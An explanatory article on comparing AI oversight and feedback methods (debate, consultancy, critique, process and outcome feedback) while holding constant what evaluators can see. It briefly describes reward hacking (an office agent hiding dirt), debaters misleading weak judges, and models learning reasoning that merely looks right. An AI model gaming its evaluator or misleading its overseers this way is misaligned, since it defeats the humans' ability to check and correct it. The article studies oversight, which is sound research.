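# Controlling for Information Access When Comparing Oversight and Feedback Methods

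## Feedback methods and what their evaluators see

Oversight and feedback methods are procedures for judging the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, either to test the system or to train it. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, looks at something the system has produced and returns a judgement, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or a mark on one line of a calculation. Researchers compare the methods by how often the evaluator judges correctly, or by how good the AI becomes after training on the judgements. The methods differ both in procedure and in what the evaluator gets to read, and comparing scores alone does not separate the effects of these two differences.

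### Why training depends on evaluators

Some tasks have known answers. If a model solves an equation, for example, a short program can compare its result with the known solution. Researchers call the answer they treat as correct, and score other answers against, *ground truth*. Where ground truth exists, developers can use it directly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards.

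Most tasks have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a coding agent should write code that other programmers can maintain. Passing the tests does not show that the code is maintainable, so somebody has to look at it and judge.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives that job to people. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a model that can already follow instructions, show people pairs of its answers, and record which of the two each person prefers. They then fit a *reward model*, a second model that learns from such labels to score an answer by itself, and train the first model to raise that score. The usual reward model gives each answer a number $r$ and treats the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

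$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The people enter this formula only through their choices. If they consistently prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model will learn to score fluency.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human evaluators with a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post of the same title, describe a simple version in which a judge model reads a mathematics question and the solution, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of favourable votes. One reason to use a model is speed, since a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and no person can read that much for every attempt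 in a training run. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that cheap AI judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

A weak evaluator does more harm in training than in a one-off test, because training optimizes for whatever earns reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with an agent that looks after an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Doing this for every training example is impractical, so they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. An agent can pass this check by hiding the dirt, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The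 equivalent for a language model is giving a wrong answer that looks right to the evaluator.

The same paper discusses the problem under the heading *scalable oversight*, which has become the standard term. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, in a way that keeps working once they reach and pass human level. Most proposals use AI to help the evaluator, so *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) and some other papers use the term *amplified oversight*.

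"The evaluator knows less than the AI" can mean that the evaluator lacks a document the AI has read, or that the evaluator has every relevant document but lacks the skill or patience to find the mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. Supplying a missing document is easier, at least in principle, than supplying missing skill.

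To test a method, researchers usually choose tasks for which they have ground truth, withhold it from the evaluator, and count how often the evaluator gets the right answer. Bowman and colleagues use a fuller design called *sandwiching*, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model more capable than they are, and experts check the result only at the end. A fixed answer key can replace the experts. The non-experts, or a deliberately weak judge model, represent people who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

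### What each method puts in front of the evaluator

In *direct judgement*, the simplest method, the evaluator answers the question or rates the AI's work with no argument or critique from anyone else. The term doesn't specify how much the evaluator can read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests direct judgement on questions about an article, both with and without showing the judge the article. The term also covers two different tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes between asking a model to solve a problem from scratch and asking it to mark someone else's solution right or wrong. Only marking resembles what a reward model does in training.

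In *debate*, two AIs argue against each other before an evaluator, called the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training on wins and losses should favour honesty. The paper also allows for questions that come with too much material to show a person, such as a ten-gigapixel image or the whole internet. In these cases, the agents reveal small pieces of the material as they argue, and the rules must guarantee that each piece is genuine. Debate has therefore included quotation from the start. In a common variant, one AI writes a solution, the other attacks it, and the judge rules on the solution.

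In *consultancy*, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate, and they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also faces a single expert who may be unreliable. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer, each written without sight of the other. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the everyday situation of asking a chatbot a question and deciding whether to believe the reply has the structure of consultancy.

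A *critique* is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, train models to write critiques given a question and an answer, and separately ask people whether a given critique is valid and helpful. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. An evaluator who had missed that detail in the passage learns from the critique both that the summary is flawed and that the story is set in a video game.

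The remaining two methods differ in what the evaluator marks. *Outcome feedback* labels or rewards only the final result, while *process feedback* labels the individual steps that led to it. Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, uses the words more broadly, to distinguish trusting a result because similar results have worked out before from trusting it because the reasoning behind it holds up. For example, engineers relied on reasoning when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, because they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by.

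When a math problem has a known answer, a program can supply outcome labels by comparing final answers, so nobody needs to read the reasoning. Labeling the steps does require someone to read it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and ask them to find the first major mistake. Developers can train a reward model on either kind of label. An *outcome reward model* estimates whether the solution ends in the right answer, and a *process reward model* estimates whether each step is sound.

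The table lists each method's typical inputs and outputs. Individual experiments differ from these, and the differences often determine how to interpret a result.

| Method | What reaches the evaluator | What label comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | The task, the candidate answers or the AI's work, and any source material the experimenter allows | An answer, a rating or a preference |
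| Debate | The task, both sides' arguments, and any quotations or evidence in them | The winning answer or debater, sometimes as a probability |
| Consultancy | The task, one side's arguments and evidence, and replies to the judge's questions | The judge's chosen answer, sometimes as a probability |
| Critique | The task, the AI's work, and a description of a flaw | A rating of the work, or a list of accepted flaws |
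| Outcome feedback | The final result, and often a reference answer | One mark for the whole attempt |
| Process feedback | The full chain of steps, sometimes with a reference solution | A mark for each step, or the position of the first mistake |

### A higher score with two explanations

Suppose a judge who has not read a short story has to say whether its captain turned her ship round because she feared a mutiny or because there was a storm ahead. The judge can only guess, and over a hundred such two-option questions, guessing will produce about fifty right answers.

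Now two debaters who have read the story join in. The one arguing for the storm quotes a line about black clouds. The other, arguing for the mutiny, quotes a line in which the sailors sharpen their knives at night and another showing that the clouds appeared only after the ship had turned. The judge correctly picks the mutiny. Over the hundred questions, the judge now gets many more than fifty right. This result alone doesn't show that debate improves judgement, because the judge has also seen quotes from the story.

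But between the first score and the second, the judge both heard an argument and read three sentences of the story. The argument may explain the difference, because an opponent was there to expose the misleading use of the clouds. Or a judge given the same three sentences without any argument might have chosen the mutiny just as often. The two scores fit either explanation equally well. They also fit a mixture, in which the quotations persuaded the judge but only a debater with something to lose would have looked for the line about when the clouds appeared.

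Experimenters have made this comparison with judges who never see the text under discussion. Michael and colleagues use science fiction stories, and they acknowledge that each round of debate reveals a little more of the story to the judge and that an endless debate could reveal all of it. Partly for this reason, they penalize the judge slightly for each extra round. Elasky and colleagues call the two candidate explanations *evidence retrieval* and *better verification*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) observes that techniques proposed across the field vary both how the systems interact and what information they can access. An experimenter who switches from one technique to another therefore usually changes both.

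The direct-judgement baseline does not remove the difficulty, though it removes a neighbouring one. A judge may know the answer before anyone argues, from general knowledge or, if the judge is a model, from its training data. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, explain that a baseline of direct answers accounts for this, so that researchers can attribute any further improvement to the debate protocol. That is fair as far as prior knowledge goes. Where the protocol also delivers passages from a hidden text, though, "the debate protocol" means argument and passages together. (The debaters in their own experiment have no private text to quote from.)

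Process feedback raises the same problem in the labels. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step four. If a grader gives outcome feedback and writes "wrong", the first mistake could be in any of the ten steps. If a grader marks the first wrong step, the label also shows that steps one to three are sound and that the error is at step four. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that the two kinds of label carry the same information for a fully correct solution, but that for an incorrect one the step label also gives the location of the error. They stop labelling at the first mistake to keep this "information advantage" from growing larger. If a reward model trained on step labels then outperforms one trained on the same number of whole-solution labels, the reason may be that judging reasoning is a better way to teach, but it may also be that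 each label contained more information. The graders may also have had different things to read, since a program that compares only final answers will pass a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Quoting is part of debate, and locating the error is the whole point of process feedback, so removing these could seem unfair to the methods. Someone who will use the complete method on the same task the experiment tested has no need to remove them. For that person, the complete method's better performance than its rival settles the choice, apart from cost.

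For most other purposes, it matters a great deal whether the gain came from the quotations or from the arguing. If the quotations produced it, giving them to the judge directly may take less work and be more effective. A search tool can pick out relevant passages without several rounds of text from two models, one of which is trying to mislead the judge. If the story is short enough, the judge could just read it. The gain would also vanish on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see, such as checking a proof they can all read in full. If arguing produced the gain, debate should still help a judge who has the whole proof but cannot see the flaw. That case is much closer to what worries people about advanced AI. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and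 reading more of a story would not close a gap in reasoning.

An experimenter cannot always give the judge all the source material. When the source is the whole internet, someone has to choose what the judge reads, and an AI that nobody fully trusts may deliberately choose badly. Debate might be worth using as a way to choose passages. To show that it is, an experimenter would have to compare it with another way of choosing them, because a judge who receives no passages is too weak a baseline.

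## What it means for one evaluator to have more information

A judge with three quotations from a story knows more about it than a judge with none. It is harder to say which judge knows more when one has quotations and the other has a summary, or when both have the full text but only one has a critique of it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) treats what a model judge is allowed to see and which model does the judging as separate variables. Statisticians and economists worked out much of the theory of comparing information decades ago, for scientific experiments and human advisers.

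### Ranking two sources of evidence

Suppose an AI's answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and an evaluator must accept or reject it. Source B offers a verdict that is correct 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Source A's verdict is correct 70% of the time. B could be someone who has read a whole article, and A someone who has read one page.

Anyone who has B can make A from it, by reversing B's verdict at random a quarter of the time. The new verdict is correct if B was correct and stayed as it was, or if B was mistaken and the reversal put it right:

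$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

Statisticians call A a *garbling* of B, which means that adding noise to B produces A, where the noise does not depend on the truth. Nobody can recover B from A because, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, a garbling cannot restore the information it discards.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) defines an experiment as any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world, and a decision problem as a set of actions with a loss for each action in each state. Experiment B is *more informative* than A if, in every decision problem, a person with B can achieve any expected losses that a person with A can achieve. Blackwell proved that B is more informative whenever A is a garbling of B. This is true because a person with B can add noise to it to obtain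 A, and then use the same rule as the person with A.

The 1951 paper also proved the converse when there are only two states, such as "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong". Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. So B is at least as good as A for every decision exactly when someone could make A by degrading B. Whether this holds doesn't depend on how likely the AI was to be right beforehand, or on how bad each kind of mistake is.

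In an oversight experiment, one judge clearly has more information than another when it gets everything the other gets and something extra. A judge with a story and a debate transcript ranks above a judge with only the transcript, because the first judge could ignore the story. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, applies the same reasoning to monitoring logs: an auditor can degrade a rich log into a poorer one, but the poorer log may not support every policy that the rich one does.

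Blackwell's order also ranks the story above the transcript, provided the debaters know nothing relevant beyond the story. What they write then depends only on the story and chance, so the transcript is a garbling of the story. An ideal judge who reads the whole story therefore does at least as well as one who reads only the debate. This is no longer guaranteed if the debaters bring in outside knowledge.

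Information theory offers a single number, the *bit*. One bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a source is correct with probability $p$ whichever answer is true, its verdict carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about such a question. B carries about 0.53 bits and A about 0.12, so a 20-point difference in accuracy corresponds to more than four times as much information. Researchers can count bits in training labels too, including labels that mark the first wrong step of a solution.

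These numbers let us separate the quality of a judge's evidence from the quality of the judging. Suppose a researcher tests one method whose judges see A and use it perfectly, scoring 70%, and another whose judges see B and score 85%. The second method wins by 15 points, even though its judges fall 5 points short of the 90% they would have scored by using B perfectly. If the researcher gave B to both sets of judges, the order might reverse.

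### Evidence that has no ranking

For many pairs of sources, neither gives more information than the other. For example, a lenient check of a computer program might run a handful of tests that all correct programs and half of the faulty ones pass. A strict check might look for a formal proof that the program is correct, which it never finds for a faulty program and finds for only half of the correct ones.

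Either check lets an evaluator classify 75% of programs correctly if half of all programs are faulty. Both also provide the same number of bits, but they differ in how sure the evaluator can be after each verdict.

| Source | Chance the work is right after a bad verdict | Chance the work is right after a good verdict | Accuracy when the evaluator follows the verdict | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
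| B | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |
| A | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Lenient check | 0% | 67% | 75% | 0.31 |
| Strict check | 33% | 100% | 75% | 0.31 |

For sources with two possible verdicts, Blackwell's rule uses only the two middle columns of chances. One source is more informative than another exactly when the range between its two chances contains the other's range. B's range of 10% to 90% contains A's range of 30% to 70%, so B is more informative. The lenient check's range is 0% to 67% and the strict check's is 33% to 100%. Neither range contains the other, so neither check is more informative than the other.

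Which check is better therefore depends on which error is worse. Let $w$ be the loss from accepting a faulty program and $r$ the loss from rejecting a good one. The lenient check accepts half of the faulty programs, a quarter of the total, so its average loss is $w/4$ per program. The strict check rejects half of the good programs, so its average loss is $r/4$. The lenient check is better than the strict one if $r > w$ and worse if $r < w$.

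When one kind of error is much worse than the other, one of the checks can become worthless. Suppose the program will handle a bank's payments, and accepting a faulty program carries a loss of 10 while rejecting a good one carries a loss of 1. Without any check, the best policy is to reject every program, for an average loss of 0.5. The lenient check doesn't change this, because a third of the programs that pass it are faulty and rejecting them all is still better. The strict check cuts the average loss to 0.25.

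The strict check can be more useful to an evaluator than even B, although it has lower accuracy and carries fewer bits. A tenth of the work that B approves is faulty, and when accepting faulty work is more than four times as bad as rejecting good work, those mistakes outweigh everything B gets right elsewhere. By another of Blackwell's theorems, a source that is more informative than another in his sense must carry at least as many bits, but a source can carry more bits without being more informative.

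Collecting more evidence of the same kind may not help. Repeating the lenient check with fresh tests will never make the evaluator certain that a program is correct, and repeating the strict check will never make the evaluator certain that one is faulty. Liu found a subtler case with three possible states. One source beats the other on a set of mathematical conditions that earlier researchers had conjectured would be enough to rank large samples, but no number of repeated observations makes it more informative than the other.

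Most pairs of evaluators may well be unranked. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, compares evaluators by which inputs they can tell apart, and expects that one evaluator will rarely draw every distinction that another draws. A judge who can run a program and a judge who has read the client's specification will each catch faults that the other misses. Which of them has more information depends on what the judgement is for. When two evaluators can't be ranked, researchers can still measure how far each falls short of the other. Statisticians call this shortfall the *deficiency* of one experiment relative to another, and *On Experiments* (2025) shows how to calculate it with linear programming, a standard optimization technique.

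### The same facts in a more usable form

Blackwell's ideal user works out every consequence of the evidence without effort. A person with twenty minutes to check a proof can't do that, and neither can a small model judging a larger one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's information theory, the coded messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would decode them, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code.

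In the cognitive science paper *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. The two are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any inference a reader can make quickly and easily from one is also quick and easy to make from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent, but a reader sees a smooth curve in the graph at once and would struggle to find it in the table.

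Larkin and Simon divide the reader's work into searching for the relevant items, recognizing what they are, and drawing inferences from them. Most of the saved effort they describe comes from search and recognition, and they stress that how much is saved depends on the reader. A chess expert looking at a board sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner looking at the same board sees only individual empty squares.

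A critic might point out that line 23 of a proof the evaluator can already read divides both sides by $x - y$, although line 4 set $x$ equal to $y$. Anyone with the proof could have worked that out, so the proof alone and the proof with its critique are informationally equivalent. They are not computationally equivalent, because the critic has done the search and most of the recognition, and the evaluator only has to check two lines.

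A hypothetical example shows how much checking a critic can save. Suppose half of a set of forty-line proofs are sound, and the other half each have one false line, equally likely to be any of the forty. An evaluator has time to check five lines and accepts the proof if all five are correct. This catches one in eight flawed proofs, for an overall accuracy of about 56%. Now add a critic who always points to the false line if there is one, and to a correct line otherwise. The evaluator can check only that line and be right every time. An ideal evaluator would be right every time without the critic.

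Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, and define the usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family can achieve, the first without $X$ and the second with it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule assigned to the true outcome. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the formula reduces to Shannon's measure. For the evaluator who can check five lines, the forty-line proof holds about 0.07 bits of usable information about whether it is sound, and the critique raises this to one bit.

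Processing data can never add Shannon information about anything else, but it can increase usable information by doing computation that the observer can't. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure of usable information to training data, explains that a feature computed from an input creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also treats information as relative to the observer, so the same data can look random to an observer with little computing power and orderly to one with more.

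When judges have limited ability, "the same information" can therefore mean two things. The judges may have the same material, so that with unlimited time each could work out whatever the other knows, or they may have the same amount of usable information. An experimenter who wants to isolate a method's effect can't equalize usable information, because any method that helps a judge predict the truth raises it by definition. Equalizing it would remove the effect the experiment was meant to find.

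An information-matched comparison therefore has to give both evaluators the same material. In the example, the judges with and without the critique count as matched, and the jump from 56% to 100% counts as an effect of critique. The comparison doesn't show whether the evaluator could have found the flaw alone with as much computing time as the critic used. A critique that quotes a document the evaluator has never seen does add material, because the evaluator could not have produced the quotation by thinking about the proof.

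### When more information makes judgement worse

Extra information never hurts an ideal evaluator, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Xu and colleagues have to assume this ability for their measure of usable information. Their condition of *optional ignorance* requires that the observer can always predict as if the extra information were absent. Without that condition, the usable information in a text could be negative. Real evaluators may not satisfy it, since a model judge can't simply ignore a long passage in its input.

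A second source of evidence can make a judge less accurate, even when both sources are genuine. Suppose a judge has both B and A, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, B is much more likely to be correct, so the ideal judge always follows B and scores 90%. A less careful judge might weight the two sources equally and toss a coin when they disagree. Both sources are correct 63% of the time and they disagree 34% of the time, so this judge scores 63% plus half of 34%, or 80%, which is 10 points lower than with B alone. An experimenter can detect such losses by giving judges more to read while keeping the method the same.

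Blackwell's theorem also assumes that observing something doesn't change it. But people may behave differently when they know they are being watched, and Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models a case in which this hurts the observer. An agent, such as a fund manager, wants to seem able. A principal, such as an investor, wants good decisions and also wants to learn whether the agent is able, which neither of them knows at the outset.

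In Prat's example, the agent has to guess which of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, is true. Half of all agents are able. An able agent always receives the correct signal when the state is 1, but when the state is 0 the signal is a coin toss. Other agents' signals are coin tosses in both states. An agent is therefore more likely to be able after a signal of 1, when the chance is 3/5, than after a signal of 0, when it is 1/3.

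If the principal sees only whether the guess was right, the agent seems most able by guessing right, so it follows its signal and is right 5/8 of the time. If the principal also sees the guess, guessing 0 when the state is 1 reveals a lack of ability, because able agents never get that state wrong. When the state is 0, either guess leaves the principal with the same opinion of the agent. Guessing 1 is therefore never worse for the agent's reputation and is sometimes better, so even agents whose signal is 0 guess 1. Because the guesses no longer depend on the signals, the principal gets the right decision only half the time and learns nothing about who is able.

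More observation doesn't always have this effect. If able agents are wrong about state 0 no more than a quarter of the time, they keep following their signals when their actions are observed, and the principal learns more about them. Prat also finds that observing consequences makes it safer to observe actions, because fear of visible failure deters agents from conforming. Timing is also a problem for the principal, because once the agent has acted, looking at the action can only help, and it helps most in the cases where the principal should have promised beforehand not to look. As a possible real-world example of harm from observing actions, Prat cites evidence that American pension funds, whose investors questioned managers about strategy, earned less on shares than mutual funds, whose investors mostly looked at yearly returns.

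The same difference in timing separates testing an AI from training it. In testing, the outputs already exist, so reading more of them doesn't change them, and an ideal evaluator can only gain. In training, the model's later outputs depend on what evaluators rewarded earlier. If evaluators reward reasoning for resembling an able solver's, the model could learn to produce reasoning that looks right instead of reasoning that reaches the right answer. Prat's model concerns people with reputations and doesn't estimate how often this happens to an AI, but it does show that a better view of the work doesn't always lead to better work.

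### Evidence chosen by an interested party

A debater picks quotations to win, so a quotation differs from a random page of the story. The judge has to consider what else the debater could have shown.

Suppose a story has ten relevant passages, and each one independently points to the true answer with probability 70%. A single passage drawn at random is then as good as source A. Now suppose a coin toss assigns a consultant one of two answers, and the consultant quotes one passage that supports it. A supporting passage almost certainly exists if the assigned answer is true, and exists about 97% of the time if it is false, since $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. Because the judge will see a supporting quotation in nearly every case, the judge should be only about 51% confident in the consultant's answer. A judge who mistook the quotation for a randomly drawn passage would be 70% confident.

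Adding an opponent who can also quote one passage barely helps the judge, because both sides will usually have something to quote. A judge who sees all ten passages can side with the majority, toss a coin in a tie, and be right about 90% of the time. How much a judge learns from a debate therefore depends on the quoting rules as well as on how much of the story the debaters know.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied this kind of problem for parties who can withhold facts but can't forge them. They tested the common belief that competition between such parties brings out everything relevant. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' interests. In the example, a judge who knows there are ten passages can count each missing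 one against the consultant. The consultant's best reply is to quote every helpful passage, so the judge can work out the full tally without an opponent.

A judge who doesn't know how many passages exist can't do this. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient for a decision maker who is poorly informed or unsophisticated. But it can replace knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are strongly enough opposed, as when only one debater can win. The opponent then has a reason to present whatever the consultant left out, if the debate is long enough to fit it in.

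Much of what debaters write can't be verified in this sense. Debate rules can guarantee that a quotation is genuine, but not that a debater interprets it honestly. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* reviews why a rational person would listen to someone who is trying to change their mind. One reason is that some messages are easier to send for people who have the facts on their side. Debate relies on a similar assumption, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Competition alone may not make that true. In an experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, two equally informed people with opposed interests advised a decision maker and could misreport what they knew at a cost. The decisions were no better than when only one of them gave advice.

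## Deciding what to hold equal

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with trials of treatments. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* recounts how Schwartz and Lellouch argued in 1967 that most such trials were badly formulated. A trial can investigate how a treatment works (an *explanatory* trial) or which treatment doctors should choose in practice (a *pragmatic* trial), but planners often hadn't decided which they wanted to know, and there was confusion even about what counted as "the treatment".

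Comparisons of oversight methods can go wrong in the same way. To avoid this, an experimenter should first choose the question, then list what the evaluator gets in each condition, and only then choose a control.

### Choosing the question

The *package question* is whether the complete method, with everything it gives the evaluator, works better than the alternative. It matters to someone deciding whether to use the method, such as a company choosing between having its reviewers read debates and having them rate answers unaided. The two arms don't need equal information, but the alternative has to be one the company would use. If its reviewers could open the document under discussion, a result showing that debate beats reviewers who can't open it doesn't give the company a reason to adopt debate.

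The *mechanism question* is whether one method works better than another when evaluators have access to the same information under both. Researchers need the answer before they rely on a method for tasks unlike the ones they tested, particularly tasks where the evaluator already sees everything. They also need it to know which part of the method to improve.

The *information question* is how much the extra material helps by itself. An experimenter can answer it by running one method twice, with and without the material. The result helps with spending decisions, such as whether to pay reviewers to read for longer or build a tool that finds relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that all their judges did best when they read the article themselves, and concluded that information "is best used directly, even by a weak model".

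One experiment can sometimes serve both explanatory and pragmatic aims. The James Lind Library's *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* describes trials designed to meet both, and others that put a small explanatory study inside a large pragmatic one. The two aims are rarely incompatible. For oversight methods, the small study can take little extra work, because a team that has already run a large package comparison can send a sample of the same debate transcripts to judges who also have the source.

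The question also affects what to measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a procedure in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so this procedure would have been more than 90% accurate with no oversight at all. They propose measuring the *agent score difference* instead:

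$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the AI argues for that one. If the judge always believes the AI, both probabilities are 1 and the difference between their natural logs is zero. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

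This is a good measure for a package question about training, because it shows how much a procedure rewards honesty. It doesn't answer the mechanism question, because a genuine quotation that helps the honest side will raise the score whether or not the arguing contributed anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to adjust for how much "information" or "intelligence" each procedure gives the judge.

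### Listing what each evaluator gets

An inventory lists everything in each arm that could change the evaluator's judgement. Elasky and colleagues publish a useful short table of what their judge reads in each arm. The fuller inventory below covers their experiments on programming problems. In the direct-rating arm, a judge model reads a problem and a stronger model's solution, and assesses whether the solution is correct. In the debate arm, it also reads an exchange between the *proposer*, which wrote the solution, and a *critic*.

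| Item | Direct rating | Debate | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and source material | The programming problem | The same problem | Yes |
| Work under judgement | The proposer's solution | The same solution | Yes |
| Reasoning shown | Nothing beyond the solution | The proposer's defence of it, over two rounds | No |
| Arguments or critiques | None | The critic's verdict on the solution and two rounds of speeches | No |
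| Reference answers and tools | No access to the hidden tests | No access to the hidden tests | Yes |
| What the judge hears about incentives | A warning that the proposer's self-defence is biased | The same warning | In wording only |
| Detail of the label | Correct or incorrect | Correct or incorrect | Yes |
| Time and computation | One solution and one judgement | One solution, a critic's check, four speeches and one judgement of a longer text | No |

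The judge sees the whole problem in both arms, so debate can't score better by revealing passages of a hidden text. A better score could still come from the critique, the proposer's defence or the extra computation. Elasky and colleagues also use the same solution in both arms, so the difference can't come from one arm getting a better solution by chance.

The row on incentives is easy to overlook. The judge's original instructions included the warning about bias, an order to work through an example, and two other clauses about how to reach a verdict. Elasky and colleagues later removed all four and measured the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The score rose from 0.661 to 0.746 with direct rating, but only from 0.846 to 0.847 with a short form of debate in which the judge reads only the critic's opening. The critic's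 advantage therefore fell from 0.185 to about 0.10. The original instructions had lowered the score in the direct-rating arm but barely affected the debate arm, although their wording was the same in both.

Matching the amount of text is a weaker control than matching its content. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested judges on stories they could not read. They limited each transcript to 900 words over three rounds, with 150 words per round for each of the two debaters and 300 for a consultant. This stops debate from winning just because its transcripts are longer. However, all of the consultant's words come from one side, so the judge may never see the passage that an opponent would have quoted.

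A judge can also learn things from a transcript that have nothing to do with the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters can support a correct verdict while choosing which true claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. They could use that freedom to influence the judge's other beliefs. Two methods with equal accuracy may therefore leave their judges with quite different beliefs about the case, which is a reason to keep and examine the transcripts as well as the scores.

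### Choosing a control

Once the inventory is complete, the experimenter can decide which of the inequalities it lists to remove, based on the question. For the package question, many can stay because they are part of the method. For the mechanism question, the experimenter has to remove those that could explain the result without the mechanism.

One way to equalize access is to give the extra material to the arm that lacks it. If debaters quote from a story, the judge in the direct arm gets the story too. This takes reading time or computation, and may raise both arms' scores so close to perfect that little room remains for a difference. It is impossible if the source is confidential, if it is too large for the evaluator to read, or if the material exists only because of the method. Giving the other arm a critique, for example, also gives it the critic's work.

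In these cases the experimenter may still be able to hand over part of the material, such as the debaters' quotations without their arguments. Borkovec and Castonguay (1998) recommend the same approach for psychotherapy research. Patients in therapy differ from untreated patients in many ways at once, and any of these differences could explain a better outcome. Adding a comparison condition that shares more elements with the therapy leaves fewer possible causes.

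Another option is to withhold the material from the arm that has it. Psychologists call this a *dismantling study*. As *Where are the specific ingredients* explains, researchers take a treatment they know works and remove the ingredient they think is responsible. If patients then do worse than with the complete treatment, this is evidence that the ingredient matters.

Withholding information is often easy, but it can make the method less effective. When Khan and colleagues stopped debaters from quoting the story, judges became less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. So even if arguments alone do poorly, they may still help when the judge can check them against quotations. An experimenter also can't withhold what the evaluator already knows. Khan and colleagues used science fiction mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their human judges were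 unlikely to have read, but this approach doesn't work for questions that rely on general knowledge.

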